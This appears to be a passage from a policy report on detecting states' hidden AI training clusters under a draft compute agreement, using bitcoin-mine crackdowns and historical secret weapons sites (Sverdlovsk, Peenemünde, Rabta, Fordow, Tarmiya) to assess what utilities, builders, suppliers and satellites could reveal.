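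Cambridge locates miners using data from mining pools, services that combine the work of many miners and can see the internet address each one connects from. Its researchers doubt that miners could have found or built so much covert capacity within a month. They think many kept mining and hid their location behind foreign proxy services until they felt safe enough to use local ones. Proxies probably also explain why the index places 3% of the world's mining in Germany, where the researchers know of no significant mines. The reported zero was therefore probably false, and the later figures are also uncertain.

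Underground miners avoided attention partly by using off-grid electricity and spreading their machines across small sites. Others used the power supply of public institutions. Fortune (2021) reports that officials in Jiangsu province linked about 4,500 internet addresses to illegal mining, and that around a fifth belonged to public institutions. The mining used about 260,000 kWh a day. If that figure covers all the addresses, each used 2.4 kW on average, less than one modern mining machine uses. Such a small extra load would be hard to see on a university's electricity bill, and the Jiangsu investigators used network traces instead.

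### Insiders who protect a mine

The Jiangsu cases also suggest that some miners had inside help, since someone at a public institution must have had access to its buildings and sockets. Fortune does not say whether managers knew, and many of the addresses could each be explained by one employee with a machine under a desk.

Prosecutors in the Russian region of Irkutsk said that a grid company had itself leased miners land that the state had set aside for public utilities, according to Slashdot's *Siberian Power Company Finds Illegal Crypto Mining 'Farm' On Its Own Property*, which quotes a Crypto News story. The miners built a farm there, and the prosecutors' office says it fined the company. The company's staff could easily have known about the farm, but their employer was earning rent from it.

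Malaysia includes anti-corruption authorities in its joint operations against mines, according to the German broadcaster DW. That suggests the government takes the risk of bribery seriously, though it doesn't show that any TNB employee took money. Miners can afford bribes. Johor police estimate that the 71 machines earned RM80,000 to RM100,000 a month, at least 16 times what each suspect received.

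Iran International reports that power company employees in Alborz province also intercepted a vehicle carrying 26 mining machines. Their employer wanted the machines found, and the police would seize them.

### From mines to AI clusters

Most of these mines are tiny by the standards of AI. The table shows the average number of machines per site or raid.

| Place and period | Sites or raids | Machines | Average | Source |
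|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, one week in July | 63 | 714 | 11 | Financial Tribune |
| Tehran province, since the crackdown began | 104 | 1,465 | 14 | WANA |
| Shiraz, Iranian year 1404 | 187 | 1,740 | 9 | Mehr News Agency |
| Johor, January 2025 to June 2026 | 16 | 158 | 10 | Malay Mail |
| Svaneti, 2026 | 6 | 150 | 25 | Qazinform |

*Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) reports 75,578 machines seized in 3,049 raids across Malaysia, an average of about 25 per raid.

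The 63 Iranian sites drew an average of 24 kW each, enough for about 18 H100s. That is just above the MIRI draft's limit of 16, so the mining record is a fairly good guide to how easily the smallest forbidden clusters would be found. Iran's low discovery rate suggests that most of them would go undetected for years, even in a country that paid neighbours to report them.

A utility would notice a larger cluster on a neighbourhood line. A site with 10 MW of IT power needs as much electricity as about 550 of those Iranian mines, so the utility would have to plan its connection. But the utility would know the site as a paying customer that had applied for power. The feeder calculation would balance, and a new site would have no earlier pattern of use for comparison. Utilities find many mines because the miners steal electricity, but a state has no need to steal from its own utility. National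 totals would not help either, since 169 MW is only about 0.2% of Iran's peak demand of over 70,000 MW.

An AI cluster can also train a model without an internet connection. Miners have to stay in contact with a pool or the wider bitcoin network, which is how authorities in Jiangsu traced them and why an internet outage may have stopped so many in Iran. The Johor mines lasted only a month, but 1,000 H100s could complete two prohibited training runs in that time.

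The biggest difference is that Tavanir and TNB wanted to find the mines, whereas a state hiding a cluster would receive any tips sent to its utility's hotline and decide which unusual loads the inspectors visited. A grid analyst who flagged the site would be informing the government that built it. The load records would still exist, but to expose the cluster the analyst would have to get them to a foreign verifier, which would be far riskier than it is for an Iranian to text Tavanir about a noisy neighbour.

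## Secret weapons sites exposed by builders, suppliers and power engineers

Secret weapons sites are a closer parallel to a state's hidden AI cluster than bitcoin mines are, because the governments that build them control their own police and utilities. Foreign governments have still learned about these sites from labourers, suppliers and engineers who had no part in the secret work.

### Project Wringer

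After the Second World War, the Soviet Union forced thousands of German and Japanese prisoners of war to help rebuild the country. It began sending them home in 1946, and US Air Force officers realised how much the men had seen. Between 1947 and 1956, the Air Force interviewed more than 300,000 returned prisoners in the American zone of Germany. It called the programme Wringer and ran a similar one in Japan, according to *The WRINGER Collection*, a history by DPMO, the Pentagon office that searches for missing servicemen.

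The interviewers spoke to people ranging from common labourers to highly skilled technicians. According to DPMO, almost all of them could remember at least the broad details of the places where they had worked. Most could therefore say that a site existed and roughly where it was. A labourer who had poured foundations would have had some idea of the site's size, but probably little idea of what it would produce.

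The Wringer reports fill 1,350 boxes in the US National Archives, and scholars of the Soviet period have remarked on their detail and accuracy. However, DPMO gives no count of the secret sites that Wringer uncovered or of the reports that proved wrong. The information was also out of date, because prisoners could describe a factory only as they had last seen it and could tell the Air Force only after their release.

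### The Sverdlovsk photograph

Charles Reeves, an engineer from the Boston Edison Company, used many sources, including reports from returned prisoners, to work out how much power Soviet atomic plants consumed. Lowenhaupt (1967), the CIA analyst who pressed Reeves to attempt this, describes the work in *The Decryption of a Picture*.

The CIA already knew of three atomic sites in the Urals. Kyshtym made plutonium, Verkh Neyvinsk enriched uranium, and a closed complex near Nizhnyaya Tura had a purpose the agency could not identify. A plant's output of bomb material is proportional to the power it consumes, so the CIA could estimate how much the Soviet Union could make if it knew how much power the plants used. CIA economists were trying to calculate this by subtracting ordinary consumption from the region's total generation. Utilities use the same method on a smaller scale to find bitcoin mines.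 Reeves instead tried to trace the flow of power through particular lines.

In August 1958, Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a photograph from *Ogonëk*, a Soviet picture magazine, of the control room in Sverdlovsk that directed the Urals grid. A diagram of power stations, substations and lines covered the wall, and someone had taped over the names and meters. Reeves had controlled Boston's electricity from a similar room, but he had never seen a Soviet one and did not know what the diagram's symbols meant.

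Reeves first recognised a long panel in one corner. Its length suggested a station with many generators, and its pattern of outgoing lines matched a Soviet trade journal's diagram of the Kama hydroelectric station, which had 24 generators. Soviet publications also said that two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to a substation called South, near Sverdlovsk, where they met a line from the east. Reeves could name four more panels by following those lines across the board.

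Reeves could check his reading against two of the region's power stations, which a British delegation had visited in 1957. One station had five generators and the other had eight. The panels that he took for these stations had five and eight dots.

The prisoners' reports helped with the parts of the network that the photograph did not show clearly. Reeves had circulated a request for such information two years earlier, and he now plotted every sighting of a power line near Sverdlovsk on a large map, which helped him trace a loop of 110-kilovolt lines east of the city. But no prisoner or military attaché had described a 220-kilovolt line running north to south through Sverdlovsk, so Reeves had to consider whether "South" was really a cover name for the substation at the enrichment plant, which was to the north. Pictures from a camera balloon ruled this out by showing the lines from Kama passing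 well south of the city.

A book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals said that a 102-mile line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" had opened in August 1951. Reeves measured that distance along the railway and arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of the enrichment plant. Another balloon picture showed that the route bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil, so the power station at Nizhnyaya Tura must have been there to supply the two atomic sites.

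He could then estimate each site's load from the stations and lines around it. Lowenhaupt does not give the arithmetic, but the basic principle is:

power reaching a site = output of the stations that feed it − power sent on to other users

In April 1959, Reeves put the load at Verkh Neyvinsk at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%, and the load at Kyshtym at 150 MW, plus or minus 30%. Nizhnyaya Tura seemed to use up to 100 MW. An American U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh Neyvinsk that July, and analysts concluded that his estimate was about 10% too high. Clouds hid Kyshtym, so the analysts could not check that figure the same way.

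The method needed a great deal of material. Reeves recalled using 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, four delegation reports, 11 reports from returned prisoners and perhaps 25 local photographs. Lowenhaupt does not say whether Wringer produced the prisoners' reports. The estimate also came late, since the CIA's later history of power supply to the Urals atomic sites begins in 1947, 12 years before the estimate.

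An engineer using Reeves's method could probably estimate the load of a large hidden cluster that had its own power lines. His range for Kyshtym, 105 to 195 MW, includes the 169 MW that the example cluster of 100,000 H100s would need. A cluster that shared a much larger site's supply could go undetected because its load might fall within the margin of error, which was 150 MW at Verkh Neyvinsk. The CIA could estimate uranium production fairly directly from power use, but a verifier estimating computing power would also need to know the generation of the chips.

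The CIA learned only from the U-2 photographs that the complex at Nizhnyaya Tura was for making and storing nuclear weapons, which Reeves's work could not show.

### Foreign labourers at Peenemünde

The German army began developing ballistic missiles at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, in 1936, according to the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Historical Background*. Foreign workers there started sending reports to the Allies in early June 1943. Allan Williams's book *Operation Crossbow*, quoted in *Leon Henri Roth*, identifies one of them as Roth, a 20-year-old from Luxembourg whom the Germans had sent to Peenemünde for starting a resistance cell. He got letters through to his father, a member of a Belgian network, and compared the noise of the rocket tests to "a squadron at low altitude".

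A worker from Luxembourg, possibly Roth, also gave the British some technical details. Back to Normandy's *On Fri. 04 Jun 1943 A Luxembourg national working at Peenemünde* summarises his report of a rocket 10 metres long with a range of 150 to 250 kilometres, fuelled by "bottles containing gas". He was right that Germany was building a large long-range rocket, but the weapon, later called the V-2, was actually about 14 metres long, had a range of about 320 kilometres, and burned alcohol with liquid oxygen.

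The labourers' reports were more useful for showing what Peenemünde was for than where it was. British aircraft had deliberately photographed the site in April 1943, before these reports began, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. New photographs on 12 June showed rockets on the ground. British analysts measured their length at about 11.5 metres, closer to the true length than the worker's figure, but put their weight at 40 to 80 tons, Weapons and Warfare reports. The true weight was about 13 tons, so even trained analysts with photographs overestimated it by a factor of three or more.

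On 26 June, Air Scientific Intelligence (1943), a British intelligence branch, reported that rocket production was probably still small. The only immediate countermeasure it could suggest was to bomb Peenemünde, which the Royal Air Force did in August. About 12,000 workers lived there, and the raid killed more than 700 people, 500 of them foreign, according to Weapons and Warfare. Historians think the raid delayed the rocket by about two months. Germany then moved production underground near the town of Nordhausen.

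### Suppliers and technicians at Rabta

In the 1980s, Libya built a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, in the desert south-west of Tripoli, and claimed it would make medicines. Imhausen-Chemie, a West German company, led firms from a dozen countries in building the complex, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Libya Has Trouble Building the Most Deadly Weapons*. Many of these firms did the same kinds of work that builders, electricians and cooling contractors do on a data center.

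Several suppliers apparently misunderstood what they were helping to build. *Chemical Weapons Proliferation* (Zanders, 1990) reports that Toshiba supplied a power station believing it was for a desalination plant, while German building firms thought their materials were for metal works. Teves, which made the cooling equipment, said it thought the equipment was going to Hong Kong, where Imhausen had built a real factory under the same project name, Pharma 150. Toshiba could have calculated the site's electrical capacity and Teves its cooling capacity, but Toshiba was wrong about the site's purpose and Teves about which continent it was on. Some of these claims may be excuses, since no firm wanted to admit that it had knowingly equipped a poison gas plant.

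Freight companies also hid the destination. The ship *Wilhelm Schulte* left Hamburg in February 1986 with Hong Kong declared as its destination, and took on chemicals in Antwerp. Zanders says that the cargo is believed to have gone to Tripoli and that the owner of the Antwerp trading company Cross Link allegedly falsified the freight papers. Belgian customs physically checked at most 2% of shipments.

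The earliest useful warning came from specialists working on the project and is recorded in a chronology that West Germany's federal government gave to parliament (Bundesregierung, 1989). In November 1984, Imhausen signed a contract to supply a Hong Kong firm with plans and expertise for a pharmaceutical factory. By July 1985, some of the specialists doubted that the factory was for Hong Kong. The customer was keeping the location secret and wanted glass pipes instead of steel ones, which the specialists thought pointed to poison gas. A source passed their doubts to the German embassy in Moscow and mentioned Libya as the real destination.

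The BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, replied two weeks later that glass pipes were no indication of chemical weapons. The pipes alone were a weak clue. American officials tracked glass-lined piping, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Gas Plant a Murky Task*, but ordinary chemical plants had begun to use it too. The specialists had also noticed the secrecy, however, and they were right about the purpose and the country, although they did not know the site.

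The BND named two wrong sites before it learned of Rabta. In 1983, it reported that Libya was probably making mustard gas near Abu Kammash, an assessment it withdrew only in October 1988. In 1984, a BND official told the foreign ministry that a former employee of a German firm had spent a year in Libya and earned a lot of money there, and the service assumed he had built a mustard gas plant. Early in 1986, it suggested the nuclear research centre at Tajura instead. An allied service reported that 100 tonnes of sodium fluoride, shipped from Belgium, had gone to Tajura. The BND noted that the chemical could be for nerve gas or for enriching uranium.

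The BND first named Rabta in June 1987, using information from an allied service, and a satellite image supported the identification that August. The location probably came originally from American satellites, which the Wisconsin Project says revealed the building site. The BND later reported that observers had watched construction there since 1986. The specialists' warning came about two years before the BND identified the site, though American intelligence may have known of it before the BND did.

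Foreign technicians who had worked at Rabta helped to establish what it was for. According to unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times, they corroborated American analysts' conclusion that the complex held machines for making artillery shells or gas canisters. The anti-aircraft missiles around the plant also made little sense for a medicine factory. Estimates of its output were less reliable. An allied intelligence service expected Rabta to make between one and three tonnes of the nerve gas sarin a day, and the BND thought production would start in September 1987. In March 1990, American officials said the plant had only recently begun making small quantities of gas. German intelligence agreed that it had made mustard gas but rejected the claim that it could make nerve gas.

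Information from business contacts and contractors' papers was also incomplete. In February 1988, representatives of German construction firms told the embassy in Tripoli that no German company was building the plant, although German middlemen were said to be involved in supplying it. That December, an informant gave German officials boxes of documents on Pharma 150, including specifications for its wiring, plumbing and insulation. The BND concluded from the papers that Imhausen had helped plan all 30 of the project's buildings, but the first check of the boxes found nothing that showed where those buildings were.

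At least one supplier may have known the truth and kept quiet. A subsidiary of Salzgitter, a state-owned German company, allegedly sold blueprints to Imhausen knowing that the factory would be in Libya and would produce highly toxic substances. McCartney reported the allegation in *The Washington Post* in January 1989, citing an article in the magazine *Stern* about an Imhausen manager's statement to investigators.

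Builders also helped to locate a second Libyan plant. Darwish reported in *The Independent* that two Thai construction contractors had said it was in Tarhunah, a small town south-east of Tripoli. The Los Angeles Times (1993) cites a German official who said European firms had provided materials and two German suppliers had stopped their deliveries. Neither report makes clear when construction began, so it is unknown how quickly the contractors came forward.

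### Location, size and purpose across the cases

The table measures each delay from the earliest known start of the work.

| Witnesses | What they supplied | Delay | Errors or gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned prisoners in the Urals | Existence and location of power lines | Probably several years | Missed an important line near Sverdlovsk |
| Reeves | Size | About 12 years | 10% too high at the one site with a later check |
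| Labourers at Peenemünde | Purpose | 7 years | Wrong fuel, length and range too low |
| Specialists on the Imhausen project | Purpose and country | 8 months after the contract | No exact location |
| Technicians at Rabta | Purpose | Up to about 4 years after the contract | None known |
| Thai contractors | Location of the second plant | Unknown | None known |

People who work on a secret site can usually say where it is, but foreign governments had often found it already. British aircraft had photographed Peenemünde before labourers reported on it, and the BND learned of Rabta from an allied service. In both cases, workers were most useful for explaining a site that analysts could already see. Workers' knowledge of the location would matter more for a cluster inside an existing factory, because satellites could easily miss it.

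Analysts could seldom establish a site's purpose from one kind of witness. At Rabta, they combined the technicians' accounts with satellite images and evidence of purchases and air defences, because much of the equipment could also have made medicines or pesticides. An AI cluster would be easier for an installer to recognise than a chemical weapons plant, but the installer would still not know whether the state had declared it.

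The specialists on the Imhausen project also raised their doubts much earlier than the other witnesses. Early warning matters for AI because a large cluster could break the draft agreement within hours. Suppliers and builders could provide information before the machines are switched on, while an estimate like Reeves's would probably come too late to stop the first training run.

### Cases that left no record

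These cases are known because somebody found the sites. A weapons plant that no worker reported and no aircraft photographed would not appear in a declassified history. Intelligence services also have more reason to write about their successes, and Lowenhaupt says that an analyst seldom gets such clear confirmation. Spy planes could also miss a site that nobody suspected, because someone had to choose their targets. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt recalls having to rank the atomic targets in Siberia and Central Asia in 1957 for U-2 flights.

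Most success stories also leave out the false leads. Besides Rabta, Zanders records reports of chemical weapons activity at Abu Kammash, Tajura, Matan-as-Sarra and near Sabhah. The BND withdrew the Abu Kammash report and could not confirm the one about Tajura, and Zanders found little public support for the other two. A verifier who received five such reports about hidden clusters might have to inspect several innocent sites before reaching the right one.

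Very few of the people who could have talked are known to have done so. Peenemünde had about 12,000 resident workers, and the accounts above identify only one or two informants. Even 12 informants would have been only one worker in a thousand. The informants' reports still mattered because one credible account can be enough to direct further investigation.

### Forced workers and paid crews

The workers at Peenemünde had much stronger reasons to betray the project than most builders would. Germany brought in people from countries it occupied, including a man it knew had tried to organise resistance. Guards watched the forced labourers continuously, and the workers feared punishment for the smallest mistake, according to Porta Polonica, a website on Polish history in Germany. Some Poles still tried to slow construction. A state building a hidden cluster could choose loyal workers and pay them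 well.

The men the Air Force interviewed for Wringer had also worked under compulsion, and they were beyond Soviet control by the time they were interviewed. Foreign contractors at Rabta worked for pay, but they too could go home and speak to their own governments. A domestic crew might have no such opportunity, because its members would depend on local employers for their next job and their families would remain within reach of the police.

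The closest match for a paid domestic crew is the Soviet staff who built and ran the Urals grid. They and their colleagues accidentally revealed information about the atomic sites through technical articles, an anniversary book and a magazine photograph. Lowenhaupt does not credit any of the staff with deliberately telling the CIA about the sites. A verifier might likewise learn from an electrical contractor's account of a successful project, even if nobody on the crew would agree to an interview.

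## What military builders and cover stories can hide

A government can try to keep builders from exposing a secret site by using soldiers instead of civilians or by misleading civilian builders about the job. Soldiers learn as much as civilians would about a site's location and size, but they work under military discipline, and foreign interviewers can seldom reach them. A cover story leaves civilian witnesses in place but misleads them about the site's purpose. Governments often combine cover stories with compartmentation, which mainly hides the site's total size.

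### Soldiers at China's 816 plant

China's 816 plant is the best evidence that a military crew can keep a very large site secret. Podvig (2010) reports that China approved this underground plutonium plant in 1966, began building it in 1967 and abandoned it unfinished in 1984. About 60,000 soldiers dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnels in Chongqing's mountains, according to the South China Morning Post's *China rebrands cold war nuclear bunker as tourist attraction*.

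Chen Huaiwen, one of the soldiers, told the newspaper that armed police stood guard outside and that people in the area "only knew there was some project". A local driver quoted in The World of Chinese's *The Nuclear Secret Under Chongqing's Mountains* said he knew nothing about the plant until the government revealed it in 2002. The government also moved the residents out of the nearby town, took the town off maps and called the site a chemical machinery factory, according to bne IntelliNews' *Project 816*.

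The Federation of American Scientists' *Former Chinese Nuclear Site Now a Tourist Attraction* reports that the plant was declassified in 2002 or 2003 and that the first public tours were in April 2010. So the public learned of the plant about 35 years after work began, and only because China chose to reveal it. The 60,000 soldiers were about 18 times the 3,300 workers that a 130 MW cluster might need.

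The case has three weaknesses as a guide. American intelligence may have found the site from satellite images and said nothing. The plant never operated, so it never gave off a reactor's heat or used as much electricity as a working factory, whereas a cluster would give off a lot of heat and use a lot of electricity from its first day of training. Soldiers in China in 1967 also had almost no way to contact a foreigner.

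### Fordow and its many lookalikes

Iran's Fordow plant, which enriches uranium inside a mountain near Qom, stayed secret for a much shorter time. Albright, Pabian and Stricker's *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* uses Iranian files that Israel seized in 2018 to show that construction began as early as 2002 under a military nuclear weapons programme. Iran's civilian atomic agency took over the project sometime after 2003. The leaders of the United States, France and Britain revealed the site on 25 September 2009.

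The delay was therefore up to seven years, depending on what counts as the start. Iran told inspectors that it had begun the plant only in 2007, inside existing military tunnels. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* dates the start of the enrichment plant itself to between June 2006 and June 2007, and also says Iran may have reused a tunnel. Counted from then, the delay was two or three years. Western intelligence services knew before the announcement, though Albright and colleagues say only that several years passed between the handover and the discovery.

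The Qom site is on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*. A military crew probably dug the tunnels, but the location doesn't prove it. The base also made the site look ordinary. Imagery analyst Brannan says in IPS's *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) that the Iranian military has "hundreds" of similar tunnel sites. A satellite could photograph all of them without showing which one would hold centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium.

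The pipework inside was much more revealing. When inspectors first visited in October 2009, they saw workers stripping the pipes out of one of the two halls and cutting away rock to make room for larger equipment. Several inspectors concluded that Iran had designed the hall to make weapon-grade uranium, which needs smaller feed tanks than ordinary reactor fuel. Two weeks later, all the pipework in that hall was gone. The fitters who installed it could have described the original layout, but the people who dug the tunnel probably could not.

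### Counting vehicles at Natanz

A crew that never speaks to outsiders still has to travel and bring in materials. In 2021, researchers at CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, used such movements to follow work on an underground centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz, another Iranian nuclear site. Defense One's *How AI Is Revealing the Secrets of Iran's Nascent Centrifuge Factory* describes how software counted the vehicles in 84 satellite images taken between May 2018 and May 2021.

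The researchers found that work on the new hall began between 30 August and 14 September 2020. The number of vehicles at the site then rose ninefold in three months and fell in the spring. They judged from this and other signs, such as hardened roads and a new car park, that most of the construction was over and that Iran would need another 18 months to two years to finish the hall.

Defense One does not say whether the workers were soldiers or civilians, but the method works for either. It would be less accurate for soldiers who lived in barracks on site and had no cars to park, although lorries would still have to bring concrete and take away rock.

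The researchers also knew in advance where to look. James Crawford, who founded the company that made the software, estimated that examining images of the whole Earth every day would take eight million analysts. Software reduces that number, but vehicle counts cannot distinguish a bunker from a data center. They are most useful for checking a site that someone has already reported.

### Half a million workers on the Manhattan Project

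The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, relied on compartmentation among a large civilian workforce. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, reports that employment peaked at 125,310 in 1944. The project had made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and he estimates that around 485,000 of them came before the war ended in August 1945. These wartime hires were 3.9 times peak employment, compared with a ratio of 3.3 at Microsoft's Fairwater site.

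Most of the difference came from people leaving. Average monthly turnover among construction workers was 20% at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, and 17% at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee. At 20% a month, as many workers leave in five months as are in the whole crew. The totals may count some people more than once, but several hundred thousand must have gone home or to other jobs knowing where a huge secret project was.

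Manhattan Project workers seldom knew what their work was for. Managers told them only what they needed to know and forbade them to discuss their jobs with anyone except designated supervisors, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy* describes a large propaganda campaign against "loose talk". Even so, there were more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). That is about one for every 400 hires, although scientists, officials and journalists could also leak, and investigators cannot have heard about every careless conversation.

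The army did not try to hide that Oak Ridge and Hanford existed. Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* reproduces an account that appears to be by General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project. He explains that banning all mention of the sites would have attracted attention locally, and that newspapers in nearby Knoxville could print social notes about Oak Ridge but nothing that would reveal its purpose.

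He wanted no news about Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. But in March 1944 a Cleveland newspaper published a story on this "Forbidden City", based on rumours its reporter had gathered in nearby Santa Fe, according to WQXR. Shortly before the bombing of Hiroshima, the army's work on an atomic weapon was an "open secret" among politicians and journalists in Washington, according to Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data. Compartmentation did little to stop people near the top of the government from talking, because they already knew what the work was for.

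### Dimona's two cover stories

Israel told one cover story about its nuclear reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, that failed within months and another that lasted for years. It signed a secret agreement for French help in October 1957 and had begun excavating by 1958. In *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*, Cohen and Burr (2015) trace the American discovery to late July 1960, two years or more after digging began. An Israeli oil executive had told an American businessman about the project, and the businessman told diplomats at the US embassy that the site would be a power reactor.

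That September, the American ambassador flew near the site in a helicopter, and someone on board asked what it was. Addy Cohen, the Israeli official hosting the flight, said it was a textile plant. He later said he had made this up on the spot, based on a real textile plant near Dimona. Photographs taken by the end of 1960 clearly show the reactor's dome, which a textile plant would not need. In December, Cohen admitted that "we have been misbehaving".

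Israel then acknowledged the reactor but said it was for peaceful research. According to the National Security Archive, Israel repeated this story to visiting American inspectors for years. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, describe an American report from December 1960 that correctly said the site was for weapons and would have a plant to extract plutonium. Until the late 1960s, every later American intelligence report they know of treated the plant's existence as an open question. Doubt about the site's purpose therefore lasted most of a decade, even though its location was known.

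A second, openly declared reactor also helped hide Dimona. In April 1958, the head of Israel's atomic energy commission mentioned plans for an "experimental" reactor to an American diplomat. American analysts assumed he meant a small reactor that the United States was supplying for a site at Nachal Soreq, where construction had begun that January. Similarly, if a witness reports AI chips and the state has a declared AI site nearby, analysts could assume the chips are for that site.

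### What the Greenbrier's builders guessed

The United States built a bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia, and claimed it was only adding a wing to the hotel. Work started in late 1958 and finished in 1962. Smithsonian magazine's *The Town That Kept Its Nuclear Bunker a Secret for Three Decades* reports that local people noticed something odd within weeks. The hole was far too big for a hotel wing, guards stood outside, and the deliveries included huge steel doors and 110 urinals. The Federation of American Scientists says the builders used 50,000 tons of concrete over two and a half years, or about 55 tons a day.

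Randy Wickline, a construction worker there, said "I mean a fool would have known" in an interview quoted by Coffee or Die. The workers and their neighbours correctly guessed that the government was building a bunker there, but most were wrong about who would use it. They thought it was for the president, when it could hold more than 1,000 people.

The maintenance staff's cover worked better. They worked for Forsythe Associates, a dummy company that looked after the hotel's televisions. The hotel's historian, Robert Conte, found it odd that Forsythe's people were contractors when the hotel employed its own plumbers and electricians. But he still did not know the truth when a *Washington Post* reporter came to ask about the bunker in 1992.

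Newspapers revealed the bunker that May, more than 33 years after work began. Conte understands that the reporter's anonymous source was someone in the federal government who objected to the cost of keeping it. The long delay is weak evidence of how well the cover story worked, because many local people had seen through it and chosen not to talk to outsiders.

### Tarmiya's hidden power supply

Iraq's Tarmiya plant is the closest historical match for a hidden cluster's electrical load. It was designed to separate uranium with powerful electromagnets, which use a great deal of electricity. Davis and Kay, who were among the international inspectors there in 1991, report in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the site had a 175 MW substation and that 132 transformers of 1 MW each supplied the main building. The example cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 169 MW in all.

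None of this was obvious from above, as the site lacked the pylons and guard posts that analysts might expect at a weapons plant. The Federation of American Scientists says the site had no visible power supply because an underground cable brought electricity from a substation several kilometres away. It also had no security fence, since it lay inside a large military zone.

A Yugoslav firm built all of Tarmiya's buildings and utilities to Iraqi designs, so its workers must have known about the power supply. Its electricians could have reported the location and the capacity, but Davis and Kay do not mention any warning from them. Iraq then used the same plans to build a copy at Ash Sharqat. Somebody who had worked on the first plant could have described the second without having seen it.

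Other suppliers each knew about only a few parts. Firms in Poland, China and Italy machined components, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, and Iraq began making its own power supplies because it feared exposure. A European foundry cast large iron cores from drawings that gave no hint of what the cores were for, and Iraq finished them itself.

Iraq started work on this method in 1982, but foreign governments didn't learn what Tarmiya was for until mid-1991. During the Gulf War, analysts had thought the site might make centrifuges or missiles. An American plane returning from another mission happened to bomb the main building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. After the war, Iraq told inspectors that the site was a transformer factory.

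An electrical engineer who had fled Iraq said he had worked on a huge magnetic separation project, and his account made the evidence much easier to interpret. Iraq had removed the machines, but the inspectors could still tell what the hall was for from its transformers and layout, which supported his account.

Davis and Kay blame part of the delay on foreign experts, who had dismissed the method as too inefficient for anyone to choose. A verifier looking for an AI cluster would at least know what equipment to expect.

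### Which jobs still need outsiders

Soldiers could do much of the early work on an AI cluster. The 816 plant shows that they can dig and pour concrete on a far larger scale than any data center needs, and army electricians could do most of the ordinary wiring. But many of the workers they would replace know the least about the cluster. A concrete worker could reveal the site's location and floor size, but has usually left before the racks arrive. The workers who are hardest to replace with soldiers work closer to the accelerators.

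A state that imports its AI accelerators must deal with a manufacturer or a smuggler, and usually with freight companies. Soldiers could take over at the border and drive the chips the last stretch, which would keep the address from civilian drivers, the best logistics witnesses to location. The customs broker, who is the best witness to quantity, might still know how many chips had arrived.

Large transformers come from specialised factories, which usually build them to order and may send engineers to assemble and test them. Factory staff know each transformer's rating, and any engineers sent to the site know where it went. A state with its own transformer industry could avoid foreign firms, but it would still rely on civilians. Soldiers could dig the trench for a new power line, but the grid's planners would still have to find 169 MW for the site.

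**Cooling.** Military fitters could probably install the cooling for H100 servers, which can use air and fairly ordinary chillers. GB300 racks need matching coolant distribution units, and a supplier asked for 69 of them would know roughly how many racks the customer had. The supplier might not know where the units were going. Teves, for example, believed its equipment for Rabta was bound for Hong Kong.

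**Commissioning.** Armed forces run their own computer centres and could train technicians to install servers. Getting thousands of accelerators to work together is harder, and the manufacturer's engineers are likely to know the most about unfamiliar faults. A foreign manufacturer would have to believe a cover story before sending its engineers.

Soldiers could replace a failed compute tray with one from a stockpile, but repairing the tray takes a specialist. A state that ran out of spares would have to go back to its suppliers. It might not run out if it needed the cluster for only a few weeks, for one forbidden training run.

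A state that makes its own accelerators could keep this whole chain within its borders, so foreign brokers would not see the shipments and foreign engineers would not get requests for help. The witnesses would be the staff of its chip factories, who might know that more accelerators had left the factory than the state had declared, but probably not where they had gone.

Domestic chips might also make the site easier to find. If they needed twice as much power as H100s for the same computation, the example cluster would draw 338 MW instead of 169 MW. It would then need more transformers and cooling, and the utility would have a larger load to explain.

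The historical cases fit this difference between imported and domestic supply, though they are too few to prove it. Israel needed a French reactor and Norwegian heavy water, and the United States discovered Dimona within about two years of the first digging. Iraq needed a foreign builder and foreign parts, but kept Tarmiya's purpose hidden until it lost a war. China's 816 plant stayed out of public view the longest. China probably needed less foreign help with it because, according to Podvig, the planned reactors were similar to those at its two other plutonium complexes.

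### A military base as cover

A military base explains the guards, the digging and the workers' silence. Builders would expect to know little about what they were building. Electrical workers would expect generators and a reliable supply, because a command centre also has computers, but 169 MW would be hard to explain as lighting and offices. Cooling workers would likewise notice more heat than those uses would produce. Installers would recognise the accelerators but could not tell whether the state had declared them, because an army might also have lawful AI systems.

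The commentator Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, argues that a military complex in south-west Beijing could hide a data center for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person. He cites *Financial Times* reporting that the complex covers about 1,500 acres and shows signs of underground construction. A nearby lake could provide cooling and mask some of the heat. Grey Dynamics' *China's Military Ambition Seen in World's Largest Command Center* reports that military experts expect the complex to replace an existing command center.

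Webster says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and describes his check as preliminary and non-specialist. He adds that China would hide such evidence if it had a secret programme. The same would be true of any other base, so it gives no reason to suspect this one.

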